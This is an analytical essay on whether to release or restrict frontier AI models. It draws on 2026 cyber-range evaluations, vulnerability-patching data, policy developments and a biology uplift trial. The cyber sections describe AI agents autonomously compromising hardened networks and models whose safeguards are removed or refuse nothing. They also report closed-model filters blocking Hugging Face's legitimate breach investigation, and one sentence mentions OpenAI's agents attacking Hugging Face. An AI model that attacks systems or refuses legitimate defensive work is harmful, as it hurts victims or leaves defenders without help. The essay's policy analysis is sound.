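| Group | Average wait for a substitute | Has a substitute within a year | Capability that release adds |
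|---|---|---|---|
| Sophisticated adversaries | 1.05 years | 61% | 39% |
| Defenders | 1.43 years | 50% | 50% |
| Opportunists | Very long | Almost never | Nearly 100% |

Release helps defenders more than sophisticated adversaries here because more of the adversaries would have found a substitute anyway. The difference is small enough that it would reverse if the model were more than about 28 per cent more useful to the adversaries than to the defenders. Opportunists gain the most under any of these assumptions.

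The rates are illustrative, and Commey notes that nobody has measured how long each group needs to find a substitute. The model also assumes that the groups find substitutes independently, whereas a new open AI model reaches attackers and defenders on the same day. If most substitutes arrive that way, restriction would delay both groups about equally. Attackers would keep an advantage mainly where they can steal models or evade the rules, or where defenders lack the staff and hardware to use what they download.

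#### The chance that a head start works

In the same model, selected defenders receive the model first and finish protecting themselves at a rate *μ*. The head start succeeds if they finish before adversaries find a substitute and before the public release at time *τ*. The chance of that is

*μ*/(*μ* + *λ*) × (1 − e^(−(*μ* + *λ*)*τ*))

where *λ* is the adversaries' rate. The inputs below are illustrations, not measurements. The first two rows use Commey's baseline rates, and the last uses Commey's example of a window that is nearly useless.

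| Defenders' average time to finish | Adversaries' average wait | Length of head start | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 years | 1.05 years | 6 months | 60% |
| 0.4 years | 1.05 years | 1 year | 70% |
| 0.4 years | 6 months | 1 year | 55% |
| 2 years | 1.05 years | 1 year | 26% |
| 2 years | 3 months | 1 year | 11% |

At the baseline rates, even an unlimited head start would succeed only 72 per cent of the time, because adversaries sometimes find a substitute first. Helping defenders work faster can do far more than extending the head start. But the formula treats defenders as a single group, so the selected companies might succeed while a small clinic remains unprotected.

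#### Why the model doesn't choose a policy

These results show who gains capability, but a policy also depends on what people do with it. Suppose a unit of capability lets defenders prevent *φ_D* of harm, while sophisticated adversaries cause *φ_S* with it and opportunists *φ_O*. Let *I* be the expected loss from being unable to recall the weights. Leaving aside benefits other than defence, release after one year is better than restriction if

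0.50 × *φ_D* > 0.39 × *φ_S* + 1.00 × *φ_O* + *I*

If *φ_D* and *φ_S* are both 1, *φ_O* is 0.05 and *I* is zero, the comparison favors release by 0.50 to 0.44. Raising *φ_O* to 0.2 increases the right-hand side to 0.59, which favors restriction. Keeping *φ_O* at 0.05 and raising *I* to 0.1 also favors restriction. Neither change affects how quickly anyone finds a substitute. If *I* includes even a modest chance of mass death, it could outweigh everything else in the comparison.

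Commey's full model compares four policies. With the baseline values, a head start of 1.72 years followed by open release scores best, slightly ahead of immediate release with safeguards. Permanent control comes third, and release with minimal restrictions, the closest of the four to unrestricted access, comes last. But that order partly reflects the penalties Commey assigned to irreversible release. When Commey tried 2,048 combinations of values, each policy scored best in some of them, and widening the permitted ranges raised permanent control's share from 18 to 32 per cent. These shares are not probabilities, because nobody knows which combinations are realistic.

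### Restricted releases in 2026

Anthropic gave Claude Mythos, a model exceptionally good at finding software flaws, to selected organisations before considering wider access. The US government later imposed a much blunter restriction, barring foreign nationals in June from using Mythos and another new Anthropic model, Fable, according to Ars Technica's *How Anthropic may have talked itself into an AI export ban* (2026).

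Fable 5 went offline on 12 June, and Zhipu AI launched its open model GLM-5.2 the next day, according to The Next Web. Zhipu cited the ban as evidence that customers can't rely on American models. When safeguards on closed models blocked Hugging Face's investigation of a break-in at the company, it used GLM-5.2 to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions by the intruders.

Safeguards clearly delayed a defender in this case, but public release is not the only remedy. Commey suggests that companies could give emergency responders a vetted model to run on their own machines without publishing it. A provider could also relax its safeguards for identified responders, keep logs and review the work afterwards.

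The US government has also tried to help defenders use their head start. In July 2026 it announced Gold Eagle, a clearing house that checks AI-assisted reports of software flaws and sends them to the organisations affected. Commey notes that the announcement gives no figures for how quickly those organisations fix the flaws. Without such figures, outsiders can't tell whether early access has protected anyone.

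### The White House framework

In June 2026, President Trump ordered a voluntary system for examining frontier models before release, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). The order asks companies to share previews of powerful models with the government, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. Stanciuc's *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (2026) reports that in early August officials completed the framework, which tests the hacking abilities of advanced American models.

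Officials planned to exempt lower-cost "open" models from vetting (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026, *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*). An exemption protects small developers from the burden that Masnick fears. But cost is a poor guide to danger if the same ability gets cheaper every year. The government had still not published the framework when CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* appeared in September, so outsiders couldn't check where it had set the cutoff.

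Later that month, Trump and six technology companies signed an accord in which the companies promised internal controls, audits and third-party evaluations. KSL's *In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump's calls* quotes David Robinson, who had recently left OpenAI's safety team, calling the accord "no substitute for hard law". The government's testing centre, recently renamed CAISSI, gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. Independent en Español's *Expertos de seguridad de IA de EEUU reportan a la Casa Blanca* reports that the centre has no permanent head and has stopped publishing its research. These problems are a serious weakness because staged access depends on trustworthy tests.

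### Bills in Congress

Congress has responded to AI incidents much as Alexander would predict. Baeza Garcia (2026) reports in *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* that soon after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, House members proposed letting the government shut down or restrict risky models. According to Stan (2026) in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, Senate negotiators drafted a bill in September that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let Washington block unsafe models, and override state AI laws.

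Mehr News, an Iranian agency relaying Reuters and Politico, describes a bill that would let a judge halt a model at the Commerce Department's request. Officials couldn't suspend a model on their own authority. The model would have to pose a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or injuries, through biological weapons, a cyberattack or its escape from its developer's control. The threshold is far below a catastrophe, but requiring the danger to be imminent could make it hard to act before a release.

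Other proposals favour open models. The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI* (2026) reports on legislation to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones.

Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November 2026. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Representative Lori Trahan is rewriting the FRONTIER Act to require more reporting of safety incidents, and audits where AI systems help build their successors. Her version would override only state laws that are less strict. At the start of December, Congress was also considering tighter chip controls in its annual defence bill.

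### China's position

Chinese laboratories publish the strongest open models, so China's policy matters at least as much as America's. In *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, Webster (2026) notes that Xi Jinping's July 2026 speech called for security and controllability as well as open source and openness. He thinks the government has not yet decided how to balance them, although some observers concluded from the speech that China had committed itself to open weights.

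China can stop its companies from publishing weights, so Webster infers that officials did not regard DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 as unacceptably dangerous. Open release also helps China by spreading its technology abroad and attracting investment to its startups. Webster doubts that fear of dissidents would lead to a clampdown, because identity checks and surveillance already make it hard to organise online in China. Cyberattacks on Chinese interests are a more plausible trigger.

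### Whether a ban could be enforced

A government could probably stop a company in its own country from publishing a new frontier model, because few organisations can train one and officials know who they are. If the United States and China both did this today, they would stop most of the strongest open releases, but they could not recall the copies of earlier models that people already have.

Banning the use of open models would be much harder. *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026) describes a congressional report from November 2026 on how widely American companies use Chinese models. In August, open models received 60 per cent of the American traffic on OpenRouter, a service that directs requests to different AI models, and most of those models were Chinese. That figure excludes companies that run models on their own machines, where billing records don't show the use. A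 ban would disrupt companies such as Airbnb and DoorDash, which say they use these models, but a criminal with a downloaded copy could ignore it.

Chip controls apply before a developer trains the model, but they also leak. The Commerce Department tightened its rules on rented computing power in November, and it also blacklisted Megaspeed, a Singapore-based data-centre company suspected of helping to supply chips to China. Yet by May it had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 chips to Chinese buyers, according to Lau and colleagues, although none had shipped.

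Narayanan and Kapoor note in their Knight First Amendment Institute essay that limiting the spread of nuclear weapons took an inspection agency, a treaty, decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation. Those efforts could at least focus on enriched uranium. Controls on AI can focus on large clusters of chips as long as a dangerous ability requires them. Once ordinary computers are enough, a government would have to search homes and offices to enforce a ban.

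## Whether defenders keep pace in cybersecurity

If dangerous abilities spread whatever governments do, safety depends largely on how well defenders cope once attackers have them. Zuckerberg predicts that giving everyone a powerful cybersecurity model would make all systems more secure. Attackers and defenders already use some of the same models, so their experience is a partial test of his prediction, though nobody has the superintelligence he imagines.

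### The work that follows finding a flaw

A model that can find a flaw in a program will find it for the program's maker or for an attacker. The attacker then needs a working attack, or exploit, which models increasingly write too. The maker has to confirm that the flaw is real, write a fix (a patch), check that it doesn't break anything else, and publish it. Everyone who uses the program then has to install the patch, and a hospital may need to test it on its own equipment first. Publishing a patch also helps attackers, who can compare the old and new versions to see where the flaw was.

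City AM's *AI risks creating a cyber crunch for the UK's national infrastructure* reported in May 2025, before the latest models, that attackers needed only days to turn a newly discovered flaw into an attack. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the GCHQ spy agency, gave that figure and thought AI could cut the time to hours.

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) explains that researchers conventionally publish a flaw 90 days after discovering it, or about 45 days after a patch if one appears sooner. This gives users time to respond. But if an attacker needs two days to exploit a flaw and a clinic needs thirty to patch it, the attacker still has the advantage when both have the same model.

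Defenders also need more reliable AI than attackers do. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, notes that attackers need only one successful exploit, while defenders must guard every route. Zhang adds that AI tools are still too unreliable for defenders to trust them fully in the systems attackers are most likely to target. A criminal whose AI agent fails nine times in ten can try other targets, but a power company can't use an agent that breaks its control room one time in ten.

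### When better tools favour defence

*How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, by Garfinkel and Dafoe, presents simple models of ground invasions and of cyberattacks through software flaws. In both, growing investment by the two sides favours attackers when investment is low and defenders when it is high. In an article for War on the Rocks, they explain that a better ability to find flaws at first mainly helps an attacker find the ones a defender has missed. Eventually the defender finds every flaw that anyone could find, and the attacker has nothing left to exploit.

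A simplified example shows how much this depends on repairs. Suppose a program has 100 flaws, and an attacker and a defender each independently find a share *f* of them. If the defender fixes a share *r* of the flaws it finds before the attacker can use them, the attacker can expect to have

100 × *f* × (1 − *rf*)

usable flaws.

| Share of flaws each side finds | Usable flaws if the defender fixes all it finds | If it fixes 90% | If it fixes half |
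|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 9.1 | 9.5 |
| 50% | 25 | 27.5 | 37.5 |
| 90% | 9 | 17.1 | 49.5 |
| 100% | 0 | 10 | 50 |

If the defender fixes every flaw it finds, better tools help the attacker until each side finds half the flaws, and after that they help the defender. If the defender fixes only half of what it finds, better tools keep helping the attacker however good they get. Even a defender that fixes 90 per cent ends up about where it started.

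In practice, people using the same model will find many of the same flaws, which makes a head start more valuable to defenders.

For AI to bring about the safer stage, models would have to find nearly all the flaws an attacker could use, and people would have to install the fixes before attackers struck. Programmers, who now write much of their code with AI, would also have to remove flaws faster than they added new ones.

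Even a model that found every bug in an organisation's software would do little to stop an attacker who got a password from an employee. ITPro's *'AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had'* reports NCSC figures showing that 88 per cent of incidents at large organisations began in one of four ways: attacks on public-facing applications, phishing, misuse of valid accounts, and attacks on remote services.

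### What AI can do in simulated attacks

AISI measures attacking ability with simulated networks called cyber ranges. One of them, "The Last Ones", is the undefended company network used to test Kimi K3. It has about 20 machines, and a full attack takes 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over. AISI estimates a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete them. The attacker starts with access to the network, and setting off an alarm carries no penalty.

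AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that in April 2026 Anthropic's Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the attack. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps, against 16 for the next best model. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from May, reports that a later version of the model succeeded in 6 of 10.

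| Model | Weights | Results published | Completed attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | Closed | April 2026 | 3 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, later version | Closed | May 2026 | 6 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | Closed | May 2026 | 3 of 10 |
| Kimi K3 | Open | July 2026 | 1 of 10 |

The later version of Mythos Preview also completed 3 of 10 attempts on "Cooling Tower", a range that includes industrial control systems. The April version had got stuck in the office network before reaching those systems.

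AISI also estimates the length of the longest task a model can complete 80 per cent of the time, measured by how long an expert would take. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 this was 16 minutes. In November 2025 AISI estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, or growing nearly threefold a year. By February 2026 it had revised the doubling time to 4.7 months, or almost sixfold growth a year. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends.

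These doubling times are rough. Only six tasks in the set take experts eight hours or more, and experts estimated many of the completion times instead of measuring them. Mythos Preview solved all six long tasks every time, so the set was too easy to measure its limit. AISI also capped how much text a model could process in each attempt, which lowers the estimates of what models can do.

#### A hardened network

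The Last Ones contains weaknesses that its designers planted. AISI's newer range, Zero Energy, has stronger security and no planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) reports that both OpenAI models broke in on every run they completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, AISI spent five months building the range and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its attempts.

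The models started with a connection to the network but no login details, and had to obtain a protected administrator's password data. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that they formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for the older GPT-6 Astra.

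AISI had disabled the models' safeguards. The network had automated protection but no human defenders, and AISI had turned off a Windows feature that protects stored credentials. A mistake in the router's settings also let the models reach internal services without first breaking into the outer machines.

The NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, Peter Haigh, warned that the results do not prove AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team. But he said the simulated network might be more secure than many real ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. Organisations with worse security and nobody watching their networks at night have the most reason to worry.

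#### How close open models are

Kimi K3 completed The Last Ones about three months after a closed model first did. At a success rate of one in ten, an attacker who made twenty independent attempts would have an 88 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. The chance would be lower on a real network that is monitored, because failed attempts might alert someone.

In their browser tests, UK AISI and CAISI found that K3 is much weaker at turning a known flaw into a working exploit. AISI cautions that its estimate of a four-to-seven-month lag doesn't predict whether open models will repeat the sudden gains of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. If they do, and the lag holds, then in 2027 someone could download a model with GPT-6 Astra's abilities and would have little trouble removing its safeguards.

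### Flaws found and flaws fixed

The best evidence on the defenders' side comes from Project Glasswing, in which Anthropic gave about 50 organisations access to Mythos Preview from April 2026. Anthropic says that it and these organisations found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity in the first month. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in version 150 of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with an earlier Claude model.

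Mozilla's experience fits Zuckerberg's prediction well. Mozilla writes its browser, employs people to repair it and can send updates straight to users. Companies that fix their own code seem to have similar advantages. Anthropic says its customers used a publicly available model, Claude Opus 4.7, to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks. Both figures come from Anthropic, which sells the models, and neither measures how many flaws remain.

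Progress was much slower in open-source software, which often depends on volunteers. Anthropic said that by 22 May it had reported 1,596 vulnerabilities in 281 projects and knew of 97 patches (quoted in Openwall, 2026). Maintainers had patched 75 of the 530 most serious vulnerabilities. A serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down because they couldn't keep up.

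Those numbers came early, when most of the reports were still within the usual 90-day disclosure window, and they may miss flaws that maintainers patched without announcing it. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) gives a more informative count, based on Anthropic's records nearly five months into the project. By then Anthropic had 26,153 findings but had reported only about a tenth of them to maintainers, because people had to check them first. Its detailed ledger listed 202 fixes, while its dashboard showed 421. Maintainers had therefore fixed about 8 or 17 per cent of the reported flaws, depending on which figure is right.

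Many findings were also less serious than they first seemed. Of the flaws that both Claude and maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5 per cent high or critical, while maintainers rated only 51.3 per cent that way. The ledger listed more withdrawn findings than fixed ones. Garrity, who works for VulnCheck, a company that sells information about vulnerabilities, still considers AI a very useful way to find them.

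The security writer Schneier is more suspicious in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*. He finds the small number of patches odd and objects that Anthropic asks people to trust it without releasing the details. He also rejects the claim that Mythos finds flaws better than other models. If he is right, withholding Mythos held attackers back less than Anthropic suggests. Mozilla's tenfold increase is evidence against him, though Mozilla may also have searched harder the second time. His objection is about finding flaws, so it doesn't address the large gap in writing exploits.

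A low repair rate means that open-source projects are a long way from the stage at which better tools help defenders more than attackers. It doesn't mean that attackers are winning, because an unpatched flaw does no harm until an attacker finds it. Even after a maintainer releases a patch, the businesses that use the software still have to install it.

### Hugging Face's investigation

Hugging Face turned to open models after its July 2026 break-in because closed models blocked its investigation. According to CBS News, the safeguards on Claude Opus and Claude Fable stopped the company from analysing the attackers' code. Requests to analyse an exploit can be hard for a filter to distinguish from requests to build one.

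The lack of refusals that helped Hugging Face would help a criminal too. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* describes tests by SaferAI, a safety nonprofit, of GLM-5.2, one of the models Hugging Face had used. GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking tasks, while Claude Opus 4.7 refused so many that SaferAI couldn't finish testing it.

Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI calls this overstated because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can change its defenses. Each may be right about different defenders, since Hugging Face had the engineers to run a large model on short notice and hospitals often lack them.

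Anthropic lets verified security professionals use its models without some cyber safeguards. Such a scheme could prevent similar delays, but companies would be better off joining before an emergency. Unverified defenders can use an open model, including those in countries where a closed model's provider does no business.

### Criminals and open models

By autumn 2026 criminals were using open models too. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*, reports that the NCSC had seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. The attackers combined software originally made for security testing, which directs AI agents to probe a network, with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". The resellers sell unauthorised access to hosted models.

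Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Shares Guidance to Tackle Agentic Threat From ARTEX-Like Tools* says that the research firm Infrawatch has tracked 10,848 services running tools of this kind. Some of these services may belong to legitimate testers, so the figure is not a count of attacks. But Folha de Pernambuco's *Reino Unido registra aumento de ataques cibernéticos orientados por IA desde setembro* quotes the NCSC as saying that incidents had made services unavailable or let attackers into systems.

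The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) mentions separate AI-assisted attacks on the Canadian government, the European Commission and a UK department. Engadget reports that an AI-powered hack took down some online services of Britain's Department for Work and Pensions for days. The attack on the Commission reportedly involved ARTEX, the tool most prominent in the NCSC's warning. Attackers can run such a tool with either an open model or a hosted one, so the reports don't establish that an open model was responsible.

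The NCSC said that none of the weaknesses involved were new, and that the tools gave attackers nothing a typical criminal didn't already have. The attackers mostly exploited default or leaked passwords and badly configured systems. But AI let criminals look for these weaknesses more quickly, cheaply and persistently.

These attacks complicate both sides of the argument about access. The victims could use AI too, and they didn't need a frontier model to change a default password, but having that access didn't protect them. Keeping frontier models private didn't protect them either, because the attackers could use cheaper models or buy access illegally.

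Defenders can still make cheap attacks less profitable. The NCSC recommends limiting how many requests an account can make and planting fake credentials that no legitimate user would touch. An agent that tries one reveals its presence and wastes time. The NCSC expects AI-based defence to become the best answer eventually, but says these programmes will take time to mature.

### The short run and the long run

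Zhang cites a 2025 expert poll by Potter and colleagues, which suggests that experts increasingly agree the balance may favour attackers, at least in the short term. The poll predates Mythos and the repair efforts that followed, and it measured experts' expectations rather than actual damage. Evidence since then mostly supports their view. AI became far better at attacking simulated networks between April and December 2026, while maintainers fixed only a small share of the open-source flaws that Anthropic reported.

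Measuring how much of the damage AI caused is harder. The marginal risk of a release is the risk it adds beyond what people could already do. Estimating it requires a baseline of what would have happened without the release. The International AI Safety Report 2026, written by more than 100 independent experts, notes that this baseline is often hard to establish, according to Zhang. The NCSC received 1,831 reports of cyberattacks in the year to August 2026 and classed 80 as nationally significant, but these totals don't show how many of the attacks would have happened without AI.

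In the long run, defenders have advantages. They can search their own code before releasing it, which attackers can't do, and a flaw stays fixed once they repair it. Anthropic also expects far less hacking eventually, after a dangerous period in which people find flaws quickly but patch them slowly. The length of that period depends at least as much on repairs, staff and the replacement of old equipment as on better models. Browsers may get through it in a few years, but a water company whose control system no longer gets updates will stay vulnerable until it replaces that system.

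### Disruption and catastrophe

Nearly all the documented harm from these attacks has been costly disruption. After an attack on a benefits system, engineers can restore it from backups, and the government can pay people late. The attacks justify spending more on security, and perhaps delaying some releases, but none came close to a catastrophe.

Attacks on infrastructure could be much worse. The Straits Times' *Britain must expect AI-powered attack on critical infrastructure within two years* reports that the NCSC considers China the best equipped to carry out such an attack. Limits on what individuals can download would do little to hinder China, which has its own laboratories. The NCSC also thinks an AI-powered ransomware attack on infrastructure is highly likely by 2028. Criminals commonly use ransomware, and such limits might delay them.

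A single flaw can also affect many victims at once. Mythos Preview found a flaw in wolfSSL, security software on billions of devices, and built an exploit that would have let an attacker run a convincing copy of a bank's website. The maintainers have since patched the flaw. If criminals find the next one like it first, the losses could be enormous, though most people would survive them and banks could correct their records.

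To cause a catastrophe, a cyberattack would probably have to cut off power, water or medical care across a large area for longer than people could cope, or damage equipment that takes months to replace. Completing Cooling Tower in a laboratory is a step towards that ability, but real utilities have operators who can notice trouble and sometimes run equipment by hand. Based on the evidence from 2026, hospitals and small businesses would quite likely have a bad few years under free access. A catastrophe through hacking alone seems much less likely, but its probability is very poorly measured.

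## Whether biological weapons are an exception

Unlike a cyberattack, a new infectious disease could kill millions of people directly, and it would spread without further effort from whoever released it. Biology is therefore the hardest case for Zuckerberg's theory that people with equal tools keep one another safe.

### Why equal tools may not be enough

If the number of new infections doubles every five days, a single case leads to more than a million new infections after 100 days. Real outbreaks slow as people become immune or stay at home, but defenders may still have only weeks to act. Even the first COVID-19 vaccines, which were unusually fast, reached the public about eleven months after scientists published the virus's genetic sequence.

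AI could speed up parts of this work, perhaps by proposing a vaccine in an afternoon, but people would still have to do the slower steps Sotos lists, such as testing, manufacture and distribution.

Defenders also can't vaccinate everyone in advance against a disease that scientists have never seen, whereas in Zuckerberg's courtroom example, each side has its superintelligent lawyer before the trial begins. Clean indoor air and good masks do work against many airborne diseases, which is why Buterin's imagined response to a pandemic relies on them. A country that gave everyone an AI agent but didn't install air filters would still leave people with little protection, even if the agents gave excellent advice.

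These problems apply mainly to contagious diseases. In the Astral Codex Ten essay, Scott Alexander points out that most of the classic agents of bioterrorism don't scale, so an attack with one of them, like a bombing, can be terrible but doesn't grow by itself. Bengio thinks armies have held back partly because a disease could spread to their own side, but that risk wouldn't deter someone who wanted to kill as many people as possible.

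### The record of small groups

Groups other than states have rarely attacked with biological weapons, and they have usually killed few people or none. Alexander notes that the median death toll of such incidents on Wikipedia's list is zero. In 1984, members of the Rajneeshee cult contaminated salad bars in ten Oregon restaurants. About 750 people fell ill, but nobody died. The anthrax letters of 2001 killed five people in the United States. The FBI concluded that the sender was a scientist at an army biodefence laboratory, who would have had skills and materials that few people have.

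The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo is a more informative case because it had money, members with scientific training and leaders willing to commit mass murder. It attempted several biological attacks in the first half of the 1990s and, as far as anyone knows, killed nobody with them. It did more harm with a chemical weapon. In 1995 its members released nerve gas on three Tokyo commuter lines at rush hour, killing 13 people and injuring thousands, according to The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence* (2026).

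Aum's failures are reassuring because they suggest that money and trained staff are not enough to make a biological weapon, so a chatbot's advice may not be enough either. But Aum's scientists couldn't safely ask outside experts what they were doing wrong. A capable model without safeguards could help a similar group find its mistakes in private.

Zuckerberg, writing for Meta, notes that people have been able to make harmful compounds for decades and have rarely caused serious trouble. He suggests that biological attacks may lack the financial motive behind cyberattacks. This is plausible for ordinary criminals, who can make money much more safely from ransomware. It doesn't explain Aum, which had a motive but lacked the ability. Violent groups also use AI when they can. According to the Irish Times, University of Cambridge researchers found that Boko Haram militants had used several AI tools,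 including to design explosive devices.

We also can't learn much about the worst case from a median of zero. If 99 attacks killed nobody and one killed ten million people, the median would still be zero, but the average would be 100,000 deaths. A short record can't rule out a substantial risk per attempt either. If groups had made 50 serious attempts to start a pandemic and all had failed, each attempt could still have had almost a 6 per cent chance of success, because at that rate 50 failures in a row would happen about one time in twenty. The true number of serious attempts is probably much smaller than 50, so the actual record is even weaker evidence.

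### A trial with 153 beginners

The attackers in these cases had no help from AI. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of how much difference this help makes, with 153 people, mostly undergraduates, who had almost no laboratory experience. From June to August 2025, the participants attempted five tasks that together modelled the production of a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus as a stand-in.

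The researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. The other 76 had only the internet. Participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory, where they received safety training but no technical instruction. The staff who assessed the results didn't know which participants had used AI.

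| Result | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) |
| Completed the cell-growing task | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Completed the cell-growing task, among regular attenders | 79.7% | 62.5% |

Only the last of these differences was statistically significant. On the core sequence, the main test, the group with AI did slightly worse.

Nine successes are too few to show that AI had no effect. The completion rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, but the 95 per cent confidence interval ran from 0.24 to 2.62. This is compatible with AI cutting a beginner's chances to about a quarter or raising them more than two and a half times. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19 per cent without AI and 40 per cent with it, so the trial was too small for the much lower rates they observed.

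The researchers calculate that the trial had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would have raised completion from 6.6 to about 12 per cent. But a rise to 40 per cent is very hard to reconcile with the results. The models of mid-2025 did not turn beginners into competent virologists within eight weeks.

The researchers later combined data from all the tasks to get a more sensitive estimate, which suggested that AI made success at a typical task 1.42 times as likely (95 per cent interval 0.74 to 2.62). They put the chance that AI helped at all at about 86 per cent. The group with AI was also ahead at 21 of the 22 stages the researchers tracked, so AI may have helped people make progress even when they didn't finish. *BioTIER* (2026), a paper on whether models refuse dangerous biological requests, likewise concludes that some uplift, or improvement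 over what people could do without AI, is possible.

Small improvements can compound over a long project. If AI made each of five independent tasks 1.42 times as likely to succeed, the whole project would be almost six times as likely to succeed. The trial showed no sign of this, since the same analysis estimated only a 1.32-fold improvement for the core sequence, with an uncertainty interval from 0.69 to 2.35.

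In some ways the trial was easier than a real attack. The researchers provided the laboratory and materials, simplified some of the work, and didn't ask participants to combine the tasks into one project. But an attacker could have experienced colleagues, a newer model, and years instead of eight weeks. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their results as an estimate of the worst case. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, helped fund the trial but had no authority over its design.

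### Lack of skill or bad advice

How much a better model would help depends on why the beginners failed. They may have lacked tacit knowledge, the skill that comes from practice, such as judging by eye whether cells are healthy. This is hard to teach through text. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, and the group with AI grew less convinced over the weeks that it was useful. If a lack of practical skill was the main obstacle, even a much better model might not help much.

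The other explanation is that the models gave bad advice. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and RAND, a research institute, analysed the participants' conversations and found that the models had often given incorrect advice, while models from 2026 were more accurate (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026, *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*). If bad advice held the beginners back, the trial is much less reassuring about today's models.

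Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), also at SecureBio, doubt that inexperience is much of a barrier. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, they argue that the simplest path to biological misuse requires only basic laboratory skills. The trial partly supports them, since more than half of the participants without AI learned to grow cells, which the researchers had expected to be difficult. However, more than nine in ten participants in each group failed to complete the core sequence, which suggests that beginners can't do much with basic skills alone. Repeating the trial with 2026 models would show how much their better advice helps in practice.

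Automation could also make practical skill less important. *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* (Turner, 2026) describes AutoDNA, a laboratory in Shanghai where AI agents turn written requests into experiments and coordinate the equipment. People still built the laboratory, prepared its supplies and dealt with some breakdowns, and the demonstrations didn't involve living cells. Turner notes that the work doesn't show that novices could do anything dangerous. The owner of such a laboratory could also check each request, which might give defenders another way to stop an attack.

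### What developers have found

Much of the evidence about the newest models comes from their developers, who can test them without safeguards before release. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025, it added safeguards meant to stop the model from helping people with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and described this as a precaution. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write in the International AI Safety Report that several companies added safeguards that year because tests could not rule out that their models would meaningfully help novices develop such weapons.

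Failing to rule out a danger is much weaker evidence than demonstrating it. Opus 4 was one of the models available in the trial, where AI had no clear effect on the core tasks. But we can't infer from the trial what Opus 4 could do for an expert.

Anthropic is more worried about its recent models. Its June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5 says that without safeguards the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers, although Anthropic judged that the model had not crossed the company's threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) says tests clearly showed that its 2025 models were well short of being able to meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous research. The company says it can't give the same assurance about today's models.

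These are a developer's judgments of its own products, and a company that calls its model dangerous is also advertising how powerful it is. But blocking biologists' questions makes its models less useful to paying customers, which gives the company a reason not to exaggerate the danger.

#### The September 2026 disclosure

The same document describes five cases in which people used Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development. The users were working scientists, and Anthropic does not claim they intended harm.

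The first case involved a platform that served dozens of life scientists, some with military links, in countries where Anthropic doesn't offer Claude. Anthropic's filters blocked a request for help with a grant application for research that could have made a virus more dangerous. In the second, a scientist was planning research on a virus with pandemic potential. Because of the filters, the scientist could use only Anthropic's weakest models, whose help the company judged to be limited and mostly clerical.

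In the third case, Claude Opus 5 drafted an entire grant application for research on another group of viruses in about an hour. The filters did not block it because the research aimed to weaken a virus, although the same knowledge could be misused. The filters also mostly did not interfere with the last two cases, which involved toxins. Anthropic had designed them to keep novices from recreating known weapons, not to stop scientists from studying new compounds that could become either medicines or poisons.

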